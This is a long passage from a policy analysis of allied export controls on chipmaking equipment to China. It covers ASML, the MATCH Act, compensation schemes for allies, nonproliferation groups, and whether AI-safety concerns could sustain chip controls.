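Chinese chipmakers could keep their machines running longer by stripping some to repair others, buying second-hand parts and hiring former ASML engineers. The builders of the EUV prototype reportedly used parts salvaged from old ASML machines. A servicing ban would also disrupt production of the many ordinary chips made on the same equipment, including some that foreign manufacturers need. It would also give Chinese chipmakers a strong reason to accept domestic machines they might otherwise reject.

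### Whether controls speed up self-sufficiency

Critics argue that the controls give Chinese toolmakers customers they used to lack. Chinese chipmakers used to avoid domestic lithography machines because ASML's gave them better yields and higher output, and SMEE sold hardly any of its 90 nm machines. A toolmaker needs to run its machines in a working factory to find and fix their faults, so a chipmaker that can no longer import foreign machines becomes both a buyer and a test site. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues similarly that a protected home market helps Chinese firms cut costs and pay for research.

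There is some evidence that the controls have helped Chinese suppliers grow. The AI Futures Project reports that Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning tools have sold much more as chipmakers responded to the controls. The AI chip designer Biren increased its revenue about twentyfold, to $184 million, in the first half of 2026. Hart attributes this to tighter controls, but the increase is so large partly because Biren sold little the year before.

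Defenders of the controls reply that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency long before the United States restricted chips. SMEE has been trying to build domestic DUV machines since 2002. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014 and announced the industrial plan Made in China 2025 a year later. Beijing's resistance to H200 imports in 2026 also shows that it will protect Chinese chipmakers even when Washington allows sales.

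More money may not bring proportionate progress. The third phase of the national fund has about $48 billion to invest, and lithography is one of its stated targets. But CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* argues that state funding often leads to duplicated work and to projects that continue because of political support after they stop making technical sense.

Researchers could test the two arguments by comparing Chinese chipmakers that may still buy foreign machines with similar ones that may not. If the restricted companies switched to Chinese tools much faster, the controls would probably be the cause. If both groups switched at the same pace, Beijing's own policy would be a better explanation. The uneven Dutch rules create roughly this situation, but the groups would need careful matching because the restricted companies also tend to be the most advanced. Researchers could also track Chinese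 market share in controlled and uncontrolled tools that receive similar subsidies.

Aishengna dates from August 2023, after the Japanese controls began and before the Dutch ones did, which fits the critics' argument. But the timing alone doesn't settle whether they are right, because Aishengna took over teams from SMEE and a start-up called Yuliangsheng that were already working on lithography.

On present evidence, controls have probably sped up the adoption of Chinese tools where those tools were already nearly good enough, as in etching. The evidence that they have sped up substitution is weaker for EUV lithography, where China has had a strong reason to build its own machines since 2019 but has not yet made a working chip with one. Faster substitution would not by itself make the controls a failure. If they brought Chinese EUV production forward from 2040 to 2036, China would still have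 gone most of two decades without machines it could otherwise have bought.

### When strict controls can backfire

A simple game shows when a stricter control denies China less technology overall. Suppose mild controls deny China 1 unit of technology a year and strict controls deny it 3. China can develop a substitute using resources worth 20 units, which takes five years and then ends all further losses. Both sides plan 20 years ahead.

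A substitute would spare China 15 years of losses, which total 15 units under mild controls and 45 under strict ones. Developing it costs 20 units, so China does so only if the controls are strict. As a result, strict controls deny China only 15 units, all in the first five years, while mild controls deny it 20 over the whole period.

This result assumes that the controls affect China's decision to develop a substitute. If Beijing would develop one anyway, mild controls deny China 5 units before the substitute arrives and strict controls deny 15. Whether strict controls backfire therefore depends largely on whether Beijing wanted self-sufficiency regardless. China's record since 2002 suggests that it did, at least in lithography, which makes a full reversal less likely there than for products China had been content to import.

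Whether strict controls are better also depends on how long scarcity has to last. In the example, they deny China more in total until year 15, even if they cause it to build the substitute. A safety strategy that needs five years of scarcity would do better with strict controls in either case, while one that needs 20 years could do worse.

### How substitution weakens the allies' case

Chinese substitutes make each lost sale harder for an allied government to justify. A Dutch minister can defend refusing to sell a DUV machine if a Chinese factory will otherwise make fewer advanced chips without it. That defence weakens if the factory can buy a slightly worse machine from Aishengna. *Hard Then, Harder Now* predicts that the target will adapt first and the coalition will then weaken.

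Companies will also argue that selling is the best way to hold back Chinese competitors. ASML's shares fell 8% on the day The Information first reported Aishengna's production. ASML could say that every older machine it sells to SMIC takes a sale away from Aishengna. But an ASML machine would add to China's output immediately, while the harm to Aishengna is uncertain. Beijing can order chipmakers to buy domestic machines anyway.

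As with long-lasting sanctions, the temptation to sell fades once buyers have settled on other suppliers. The coalition is probably weakest before that point, when Chinese tools are good enough to weaken the security argument for controls but not good enough to replace allied tools in the Chinese market. Etching and deposition tools may already have reached this stage. DUV machines are approaching it, and China still provided about 16% of ASML's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to The Straits Times. EUV machines are probably at least several years away from it, since China has no substitute that would weaken the Dutch government's reasons for refusing to allow exports.

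## Paying allies, binding them or compelling them

The United States could keep its allies in the coalition by paying for their lost sales, by building an organisation that makes the controls harder to abandon, or by using American law to control what allied companies sell. In December 2026 Congress was close to choosing compulsion through the MATCH Act. Lawmakers have given much less attention to payments and institutions, although the evidence from cartels and sanctions is more favourable to them.

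### What it would cost to pay ASML

Compensation should work best when payments stop as soon as a country breaks the agreement. A government that leaves then loses money as well as security, much as a cartel member loses its extra profits. Cartels with compensation schemes collapsed less often than those without, though trust between members may explain part of the difference.

The payment doesn't have to cover the whole loss. If a member receives c in every year that it withholds, the condition from the cartel section becomes:

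δ ≥ (ms − c) / (b + (m − 1)s)

The earlier example of an ally that doubts American commitment used a discount factor of 0.64. If that ally is one of two equal suppliers (m = 2), with s = 0.5 and b = 1, it needs a factor of at least 0.67 to stay without a payment, so it leaves. A payment of 0.04 a year, or 8% of its forgone sales, would keep it in. If Chinese substitutes reduce the security benefit to 0.6, the necessary payment rises to 0.30, or 59% of forgone sales. The allies would therefore have to pay more as the controls became less effective.

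ASML's figures give an idea of the sums involved. It earned 33% of its €32.7 billion revenue in 2025 from China, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, estimated that a full ban on servicing machines in China could cut revenue by 14 to 15% and operating profit by 16 to 17%. His estimate probably includes some lost machine sales, because ASML expects China to provide 20% of its revenue in 2026, and the estimated loss is nearly three-quarters of that. For larger losses, the table uses the same ratio of lost profit to lost revenue, with 2025 revenue and an operating margin of about 35%.

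| Loss | Revenue per year | Operating profit per year | Operating profit over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dassen's estimate for a servicing ban | €4.7 billion | €1.9 billion | €9 billion |
| All Chinese business, at the share expected for 2026 | €6.5 billion | €2.6 billion | €13 billion |
| All Chinese business, at the 2025 share | €10.8 billion | €4.3 billion | €21 billion |

Lost profit is the better measure of what ASML would need, since the company doesn't have to build machines it can't sell. The middle estimate of that loss is about $15 billion over five years, less than a third of what the latest phase of China's national chip fund has to invest.

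The real loss could be smaller, because other customers are buying more. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. The machines the bill targets account for about a fifth of ASML's expected 2026 revenue, according to the Dutch newspaper Financieele Dagblad. If both figures are right, ASML expects about $36 billion from its other sales, compared with about $25 billion from customers outside China in 2025. But the table covers only ASML, so it leaves out Tokyo Electron, ASML's German suppliers and the cost of any Chinese retaliation against other industries.

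### Who would pay, and how

If the Dutch government alone subsidised ASML, Dutch taxpayers would bear the whole cost of a policy that benefits every ally. The subsidy would also need the European Commission's approval under EU state aid rules. A shared loss fund would divide the cost among the allies. If the United States, Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands contributed in proportion to national income, the United States would pay about 70% of a yearly bill of €2.6 billion, or €1.8 billion, and the Netherlands would pay about 3%, or €80 million.

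The members would have to agree on how much ASML had lost, but nobody can observe how many machines it would have sold without the controls. The company would have an incentive to overestimate. It might also claim compensation for sales that it would have lost to Chinese toolmakers anyway.

Purchase commitments avoid that argument. Allied governments could require the chip factories they subsidise to order a set number of DUV machines, which would give ASML actual sales to replace its Chinese orders. This could be wasteful, because China's absence from the market doesn't create demand for chips elsewhere. The commitments would also last only as long as the factory projects.

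Market access costs the public least, but it can reward the wrong companies. For example, preferred access to American AI chips helps a Dutch data centre but not ASML. Governments can also withdraw access easily, as the United States did when it abandoned the AI diffusion rule, which favoured 18 allies, within four months.

Congress has given little attention to any of these. The MATCH Act, as introduced in the U.S. House in April 2026, directs officials to assess incentives for allies but provides no money for them. ChinaTalk notes that the Senate version puts more emphasis on "positive incentives" and is otherwise the same in substance.

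### Building a standing body

A permanent body could keep a common list of restricted machines, share records of licence applications and set dates for revising the rules. Each of these tasks would address a weakness the coalition has already shown.

With a common list, the allies could start new controls on the same day. American toolmakers would not have to stop selling months before their competitors, and Chinese buyers would have less time to stock up from countries that had not yet acted.

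Shared licensing data would show a government when its refusal had sent the buyer elsewhere. If the Dutch government refused to let ASML sell a DUV machine, Japanese officials could check whether Nikon was seeking to fill the same order before granting it a license. A similar EU rule already requires a member state to consult any other member that has refused an essentially identical sale in the past three years, though the state considering the sale may still approve it.

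A joint register of machines and their locations could also settle accusations by letting the allies check them. In June 2026 American officials claimed that one of ASML's most advanced machines had reached China. *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that ASML denied the claim and that nobody has published evidence for it.

With agreed review dates, the allies would not need a new diplomatic campaign for every generation of machines. But if the dates were published, Chinese companies would know when to stockpile. To prevent that, the allies would have to negotiate in private and apply each change on the day they announced it, which is hard when several governments must consult their companies.

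Governments have taken some steps towards plurilateral controls, which are agreed by a smaller group than the Wassenaar Arrangement. In September 2024 the United States restricted quantum computers and some advanced chipmaking technology, and waived the licence requirement for countries that adopted equivalent controls. In September 2025 the European Commission added similar items to the EU's own list after Russia blocked agreement on them in Wassenaar. This approach gets around the Russian veto, but each government still decides for itself whether to license a sale to China.

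Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, has more members and requires less of them on exports. It coordinates supply chains for chips and AI to reduce dependence on China. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia belong to it, and the Netherlands and the European Commission joined on 23 June 2026. The founding declaration is a political statement rather than a treaty. Its signatories pledge to cooperate on minerals, chipmaking, energy and data centres, and to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. The declaration contains no common control list and no penalty for a member that sells to China.

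The Dutch government evidently did not think that joining Pax Silica committed it to tighter controls. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed the declaration on a trip to Washington made mainly to argue against the MATCH Act. Gore-Langton reports that the cabinet hoped to look like a reliable partner and so persuade Congress that the existing restrictions on ASML were enough. Pax Silica could still become useful if its members added a small working group on chipmaking tools, since the officials would already be meeting.

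A stronger body would face several obstacles. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it would be hard to give TSMC's home government a formal seat. A unanimity rule would let one member hold up the rest, as Slovakia and France did with the EU's blacklist. Under majority voting, the Netherlands might have to accept limits on its largest company after voting against them. Drezner's work on sanctions suggests that institutions make cooperation more effective, but he found no clear effect on how long sanctions last. Such a body could have stopped Washington from licensing the H200 only if the United States had agreed to submit its own chip exports to review.

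### What the MATCH Act would require

The April text of the MATCH Act calls for two measures from every ally that makes chipmaking equipment. The first is a ban on selling certain tools anywhere in China, except to existing plants owned by foreign companies such as Samsung. The tools include every immersion DUV machine, however old or slow, and some etching and deposition equipment. This would end the Dutch practice of letting some Chinese firms buy the NXT:1980i.

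The second demand is that allies refuse equipment and servicing to any Chinese-owned plant that makes advanced chips, and to all facilities of Huawei, SMIC, CXMT and two other large chipmakers. Servicing includes remote help, software updates, training and maintenance advice. The ban would also cover Chinese toolmakers, so Aishengna could lose the Japanese parts its lithography machines still need.

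| Time after the act becomes law | What American officials must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Open talks with allied governments |
| 60 days | List the equipment and factories covered |
| 90 days | Brief Congress on the talks and on possible incentives |
| 150 days | Certify that every allied supplier has comparable controls, or extend American controls to those that lack them |
| 240 days | Meet the final deadline, if they have used a one-time waiver of up to 90 days |
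| 5 years | None; the act expires |

If the president signed the act in late December 2026, the allies would have until late May 2027, or late August with the waiver. Officials could grant the waiver only if an ally was already taking concrete steps to comply. They would also have to accept the risk, mentioned in the text, that China might use the extra time to stockpile.

After the deadline, the United States would claim jurisdiction over the equipment of any ally that had not complied. It could base this claim on any amount of controlled American content, or on a single chip made with American technology. Officials could instead cut off essential components rather than regulate the finished machine. According to ChinaTalk, a company that kept servicing restricted machines could face fines, the loss of American technology and the seizure of assets.

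An ally that adopted equivalent controls could have the American ones lifted. If the United States later found that the ally had materially weakened its rules, it would have to reimpose its controls within 60 days. In June the bill's sponsor, Michael Baumgartner, offered the House a revised version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would explicitly count lenient licensing, the kind of backsliding that is hardest to see from outside, as weakening.

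The April text has its own weakness. In addition to a fixed minimum list, it covers tools for which China has no comparable high-volume product on the day the act becomes law. If Chinese toolmakers catch up two years later, the controls do not automatically end, and allied companies could be giving up sales for very little security benefit.

### Whether it is in the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to the conservative think tank American Compass. Semafor reported that the White House opposed the act and the two chip bills accompanying it.

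Faisal reports that congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December to put the act in the final defence bill for 2027 but had not yet published the text. The act was therefore likely but not certain to be included, and its wording could still change.

Baumgartner's June amendment gave allies 240 days and softened the servicing rules, requiring a licence but not requiring officials to refuse it. According to Faisal, the version negotiated for the defence bill returned to 150 days but kept the softer approach to servicing, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. A president who opposed the bill or wanted something from Beijing could grant that permission freely, but the act would still shift the decision from The Hague to Washington.

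### What the sponsors and the allies say

Office of Senator Ricketts (2026) presents the bill as a way to apply the same controls to American and allied companies, and Baumgartner told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that he wanted the United States and its allies to "move in lockstep". ASML and Tokyo Electron still service advanced Chinese factories after years of negotiation, so the sponsors have reason to doubt that more talks alone would stop them.

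ChinaTalk adds that the act would stop future presidents from trading away the controls on tools in a deal with China. That would help, because American policy on chips has changed often. But ChinaTalk overstates the act's permanence. The April text expires after five years, which gives Chinese buyers and reluctant allies a reason to wait.

The Dutch government does not accept that Congress should decide. It called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). It prefers to judge licences case by case, and fears that a ban would speed up Chinese toolmaking and harm European industry. On 27 November Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and promised to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*).

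Three days later, several EU trade ministers raised the matter with the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined their meeting by video. Xinhua reports that Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, told reporters that European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage". He offered to deepen coordination with the United States "on an equal footing". Zeiss, which makes ASML's optics, warned that the American measures could disrupt chip supply chains worldwide.

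Šefčovič and the sponsors are partly talking about different things. He may be right that European companies obey European rules, but Congress's complaint is that those rules allow too much. Evidence of good enforcement would not answer that complaint. Even if the rules do have a gap, that would not settle who has the right to close it.

His offer gives the two sides something to negotiate. The Commission could, for example, accept a common rule on servicing in return for a say when the allies decide what the next rule will cover. The Dutch and Japanese exemptions from the December 2024 American controls worked partly this way.

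### How quickly a servicing ban would work

A ban on new sales may come too late to slow China's memory chip makers much. CXMT and another Chinese memory maker, YMTC, have stockpiled enough of ASML's DUV machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+. Servicing matters more, since over 300 ASML systems operate in China. IO+ expects yields to fall within 12 to 18 months without ASML's help. ChinaTalk cites experts who think the machines could stop working within a year, but doubts that all of them would.

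If ASML and Tokyo Electron had to leave China, Chinese chipmakers could hire the two companies' servicing staff, who are mostly local engineers. Parts would be harder to replace than staff. A DUV machine regularly needs a new laser light source, which usually comes from Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in California, or from the Japanese company Gigaphoton. ChinaTalk names Beijing RSLaser as a possible Chinese substitute and expects unauthorised suppliers to copy some parts. The ban would probably reduce Chinese chip output for some years but not stop it, and the effect would depend heavily on whether Japan also withheld parts.

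A servicing ban could also cause chip shortages outside China, which Gore-Langton compares to the Nexperia shortage of 2025. ASML could face legal trouble under Chinese rules that penalise companies for obeying foreign restrictions.

### How companies and governments respond to pressure

American pressure has often worked on companies even when their governments objected. After the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, it threatened to penalise foreign companies that did business in Iran. The EU forbade European companies to comply, but many left anyway, including the French oil company Total, because they could not risk losing access to American finance and customers. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 for a similar reason. In the 1982 pipeline dispute, by contrast, European companies went ahead with their governments' support, and the United States backed down.

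ASML's position is closer to Total's. It cannot make its machines without American components, and it sells to American chipmakers. The sponsors therefore have good grounds for claiming that compulsion would change the company's behaviour within months. The record gives less reason to expect compulsion to change the Dutch government's view of the controls. The United States would still need that government to inspect shipments, prosecute smugglers and restrict the next generation of machines.

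Critics warn that allies will respond by removing American technology from their products. This has happened before. In 1999 Congress put commercial satellites under the much stricter rules that govern weapons exports. A French manufacturer, now called Thales Alenia Space, developed satellites it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and a Chinese rocket launched one in 2007. The company dropped the line around 2013, after the United States penalised an American supplier whose controlled parts had gone into some of the satellites. By then Congress had decided to allow looser rules for most commercial satellites.

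The satellite case supports the warning, but the effect took years, and in lithography it would probably take longer. ASML could buy more DUV light sources from Gigaphoton, but its EUV light sources depend on Cymer's work in California. To escape the American rules, ASML would have to replace its American parts and also use chips from a factory with no American tools. No such factory outside China now makes advanced chips.

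Compulsion could therefore last the act's five years without allied companies escaping it, but each use would strengthen the case for European and Japanese alternatives to American parts and make compulsion harder to repeat. An ally that expects to lose control of its exports whenever it relies on American technology has a reason to design its next machine with less of it, even if it obeys the rules on the current one.

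## Whether a safety purpose could replace rivalry with China

If relations between the United States and China improved, fear of an AI disaster might still give the allies a reason to withhold chips. The same fear might also persuade governments that never shared American fears of China. No governments have yet formed a supplier coalition for this purpose. The closest evidence is from four groups that restrict dangerous goods without naming a rival. They have lasted between 30 and 51 years, partly because they let members keep selling to most customers.

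The end of CoCom shows how a coalition can weaken when it loses its rival. After the Soviet threat ended, its members kept cooperating but mostly stopped denying sales jointly. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, they kept a common control list but gave up the power to block one another's sales. In 2000 an American official, William Reinsch, told the Senate that Wassenaar's most advanced economies saw China as "an important market, not a threat", according to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026).

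The Wassenaar list did help the chip coalition later, because it already covered EUV machines when American officials lobbied against ASML's sale to China. The list named no rival and made it legally easy to refuse the sale, but the refusal probably would not have happened without worries about China.

### Four groups that name no rival

The four groups are informal and decide by consensus, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and security. Their members agree on lists of goods that need an export licence, whatever the destination. Each government then decides for itself whether to grant a licence.

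| Group | Formed | What it restricts | Members | Where it gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear materials, equipment and technology | 48 countries | Exempted India from its main rule in 2008 |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons | 42 countries and the EU | Individual licensing mistakes |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and drones able to deliver weapons of mass destruction, and their parts | 35 countries | The United States loosened the rule on drones by itself in 2020 |
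| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | 42 countries | Russia has blocked new controls since 2022 |

The groups have existed for a combined 161 years, and none has closed. If they all faced the same constant risk of closing, a risk above about 2% a year would be hard to reconcile with that record. Cartels broke up on their own at a rate of about 5% a year. But the comparison overstates how durable the groups are, because it leaves out CoCom, which did close, and counts a group as surviving even after its members have waived an important rule.

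The Nuclear Suppliers Group waived such a rule for India, whose 1974 nuclear test had prompted the group's creation. The test broke India's promises to Canada and the United States to use their nuclear exports only for peaceful purposes. In 1992 the group agreed that countries without recognised nuclear weapons status could buy most nuclear goods only if they opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India refused, which kept it out of the market for 16 years, until the group granted the waiver in 2008.

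The Bush administration wanted closer ties with India and spent three years campaigning for an exemption. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted longest, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. Several members wanted trade to stop automatically if India tested another weapon, but they got only a promise that the group would meet to discuss it. The group acts by consensus, which had made the exemption hard to obtain but then allowed any one member to block a new ban. France and Russia already had preliminary nuclear agreements with India and expected to sign them within weeks. China later sold reactors to Pakistan over the objections of other members.

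Commercial interests weakened the missile group's controls too. Under its guidelines, members should refuse nearly all sales of missiles or drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. China, which is not a member, sold armed drones to Middle Eastern countries that American companies wanted as customers. The United States proposed treating slower drones less strictly but couldn't get the other members to agree. In July 2020 it announced that it would do so anyway.

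Australia convened the first meeting of the Australia Group after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. The group has grown from 15 countries to 42, plus the EU, according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *40th anniversary of the Australia Group* (2025). *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) explains that the group's control lists have become the international standard in practice, even though they are not binding. Members have still made serious mistakes. Between 2004 and 2010, Britain issued five licences to export sodium fluoride to Syria for stated civilian uses, though the chemical can also help make the nerve agent sarin. But no member has broken openly with the group the way the United States did with the missile rules.

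Russia has been the main obstacle in Wassenaar. It has vetoed several major additions to the control list since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. It has also held up Montenegro's application to join, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updates on lasers, imaging sensors and parachutes, but none on chip technology. American and allied officials have discussed continuing without Russia, according to WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024), but SIPRI notes that such ideas have gained little support.

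Wassenaar still gives governments a place to work out the technical details of a control. According to SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a growing number of states have used their own laws to control the items Russia blocked. But American interest has declined. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings.

Consensus slows changes to a control list, as it did in CoCom. A slow-changing list works for chemical weapons, whose ingredients also change slowly, but much less well for chips. A chip list that stays the same for five years will miss new products and keep restricting some that no longer matter.

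### What kept the groups together

The Australia Group has held together best, probably because its members all fear the same danger, give up little trade and apply the same rules to every buyer. The other groups had problems where at least one of these conditions was weak, but four cases are too few to show how much each condition matters.

The nuclear group formed after India exploded a nuclear device, and the chemical group formed after Iraq killed people with chemical weapons. No government could dismiss either event. AI has not yet caused a disaster on that scale, so governments that want to act on the danger have to rely on forecasts and experiments, which they may disagree about more than they would about an actual attack.

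Commercial losses stayed small in the chemical group because its members approve most sales. A pesticide maker can usually buy a listed chemical once officials have checked what it is for. The nuclear and missile groups relaxed their controls when members saw a large market they could not otherwise enter. China's market for chipmaking tools is much larger, so controls meant for safety would have to withstand more commercial pressure than these groups usually faced.

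In the model from the cartel section, licensing could allow a weaker motive to support a narrower control. Suppose, for illustration, that an ally's security benefit of b = 1 consists of 0.7 from rivalry with China and 0.3 from AI safety, and that its forgone sales are s = 0.5. If better relations reduce the rivalry part to 0.1, the total benefit falls to 0.4, which is less than the forgone sales, so the ally leaves however patient it is. But if it can safely approve two-thirds of the sales, s falls to about 0.17. With no rival to take its customers, the ally then needs a discount factor of only about 0.42 to keep refusing the rest.

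That works only if officials can tell a safe sale from a dangerous one. Inspectors can check a buyer's claim that a chemical is for making pesticides by visiting the buyer's pesticide plant, but a data centre can run a harmless service one week and train a dangerous model the next. Until monitoring improves, suppliers may have to choose between refusing many harmless sales and allowing some dangerous ones.

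An export control is easier to defend if it applies to every buyer, because no country can complain of being singled out. SIPRI warns that controls aimed at particular states could undermine the legitimacy of export controls in general. But a general rule also has to apply to friendly countries. India got its exemption because the most powerful supplier wanted a friendly country to receive what the rule forbade.

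### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a coalition of this kind for AI chips. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, models it on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars members from exporting nuclear material to most states unless the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect its use. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that regulate frontier AI to a common standard. A new International AI Agency would help set the standard and check compliance. A state that failed the check could regain access by passing later.

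Belfield proposes building the agreement in four steps. First, companies would give each advanced chip an identity number and report every transfer to a registry, which could start with Nvidia, TSMC and four large technology companies. Second, governments would make each holder responsible for the chips in its possession and carry out random audits. Third, later chips would contain security hardware that could, for example, confirm their location. Fourth, members would cut off states that lacked adequate safety rules. The first three steps would strengthen existing controls even without the fourth, so governments could begin without committing to it.

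He gives several reasons why supplier states would join. Their concerns about China and their alliances with the United States would still motivate them. They would also fear an accident or attack involving a dangerous model trained in a country with weak rules. Governments that regulate their own AI companies would not want competitors to move to a "compute haven", which would attract AI developers as a tax haven attracts money. Once the agreement was running, states would join to keep their access to chips.

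There are also few suppliers. Belfield cites a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use product the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls, whereas many steps in AI chip production have one to three. Only about one in 400,000 chips is an advanced AI chip, so the agreement would leave nearly all the chip trade alone.

His argument about compute havens is his most useful, because it would still apply if relations with China improved. But it works only for governments that have rules to protect. The EU's AI Act has imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models since August 2025, and South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026. Japan's 2025 law relies mainly on voluntary cooperation and sets no penalties. The Dutch and South Korean governments therefore have more reason than Japan's to worry about being undercut, though none of these laws yet costs developers much compared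 with what ASML could lose in China.

Belfield considers three objections. The first is that the agreement would encourage smuggling, domestic chipmaking and methods that need less compute. He answers that existing controls already encourage all three, that smuggling is small in scale and that self-sufficiency is years or decades away. The agreement could therefore remain useful for some time despite smuggling and domestic production. But he acknowledges that large algorithmic improvements would weaken the case for his proposals, and estimates of algorithmic progress suggest that these are already happening.

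The second objection is that the agreement would divide the world into states that may have advanced AI and states that may not, as critics say the NPT does with nuclear weapons. Belfield expects resentment from large chip importers without strong AI rules, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. He does not answer the objection directly, and the American record suggests that such buyers could get exemptions. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved large chip sales to companies in both countries, requiring security measures and reporting but not national regulation of frontier AI.

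The third objection is that China would see the agreement as another hostile act. Belfield replies that the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips, which the controls he was describing did not. He assumed bipartisan support would keep those controls in place for the foreseeable future. The United States has since licensed some of the chips they covered, so China may have less reason to accept inspections in return for chips.

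*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further, proposing production quotas, chip tracking and hardware limits that would let governments halt training runs above a set size. The paper explicitly does not assume that the political will already exists. Both proposals show that governments would have the means to act if they accepted the commercial losses, but not that they would accept them.

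### The reasons governments have given

The Dutch and Japanese governments have justified their chip controls mainly by military risk. The Dutch rules, Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), state that the restricted tools can make chips for advanced weapons and weapons of mass destruction. They also cite other, unspecified long-term risks to the security of the Netherlands and its allies. The rules cover every destination outside the EU and mention neither China nor AI.

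WorldECR's *Dutch confirm additional semiconductor export controls* (2023) reports that an earlier letter to the Dutch parliament listed three aims: preventing military and other undesirable uses, avoiding long-term strategic dependence and maintaining Dutch technological leadership. Only the first resembles a safety purpose. The third could become a reason to relax the controls if lost sales left ASML with less money for research. In *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), the Dutch government again cited security and military uses when it added older DUV machines to the controls.

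Japan's trade minister said the country's 2023 export rules were meant to prevent military use of Japanese technology, according to his ministry, METI. The rules also supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement and take account of other countries' controls on chipmaking tools, according to a METI summary. One Japanese official told Reuters of "an odd discomfort" with the American approach and said there was no need to name a country, Verdict reported.

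These official reasons are weak evidence of what the two governments privately feared, because naming China could have invited retaliation and both governments acted after months of talks with the United States about China. Even so, the wording could matter if relations improved, because a rule about military uses, unlike one against selling to a rival, could still have a purpose after the rivalry ended. Officials would be more likely to keep the rule and approve more licences under it, which is roughly what Wassenaar allows.

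Part of the Dutch policy has also become harder to repeal. In November 2025 the government moved its controls on the more precise DUV machines from national law to the EU's common list, according to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025). Removing those controls now requires an EU decision. The older DUV models remain under Dutch rules alone, and the Dutch government still decides on licences for both groups of machines.

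Dutch law might allow chip controls for a safety purpose without a new statute. The present controls rest on public security, which includes preventing terrorism and could arguably cover a serious AI accident. Japan's law refers to international peace and security, which fits an AI-assisted attack better than an accident.

Allied governments have expressed concern about AI risk, but they have mostly kept that concern separate from their policy on chip exports. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and others agreed to work on defining thresholds at which the risks from advanced AI become severe. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The Paris declaration contained no such thresholds and no commitment on chip exports. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands signed it, as did China, but the United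 States and Britain did not.

The Pax Silica declaration links AI to chips, but it does not commit members to withhold chips from a developer because its models are unsafe. An ally that wanted to justify a refusal on those grounds could cite little from its own past statements.

### Whether the United States must accept limits at home

Past export controls suggest that the United States would not strictly need to limit its own AI companies for allies to believe its safety case. Some people argue that it would, because allies may otherwise suspect that safety is an excuse for protecting an American lead. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, and many states without such weapons still agreed to restrict nuclear exports. The United States also made new chemical weapons from 1987 to 1990 while it belonged to the Australia Group, whose members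 coordinate controls on exports that could be used to make such weapons.

Partial limits still helped. During the NPT negotiations, West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear facilities to the same inspections. The offer excluded the American arsenal but addressed much of the commercial complaint. A comparable offer for AI would let international inspectors check large American data centres on the same terms as foreign ones.

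A simple calculation also counts against the strict version. Suppose American and Chinese developers each have a 10% chance a year of causing a disaster that would harm everyone, independently of each other. The combined risk is 19% a year. If withholding chips removed the Chinese risk entirely, the combined risk would fall by nine percentage points, to 10%. If American limits had already cut the American risk to 2%, withholding chips would lower the combined risk by 9.8 points, only slightly more. An ally that believed these figures would have nearly as much reason to withhold chips without American restraint as with it.

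The answer changes if American developers are very likely to cause the disaster themselves. If that risk is 50%, the gain from withholding chips falls to five percentage points. It could fall further if cutting off China made American companies feel safe enough to take more risks, or if China responded by stealing American models.

Allies also have to judge whether the danger is real, partly from how the United States behaves. If officials in Washington say that large training runs could end in disaster but let American companies carry them out freely, a Dutch minister could reasonably conclude that the officials don't believe it, and would then expect less benefit from the controls. Revenue from American chip sales to China makes such doubts more plausible.

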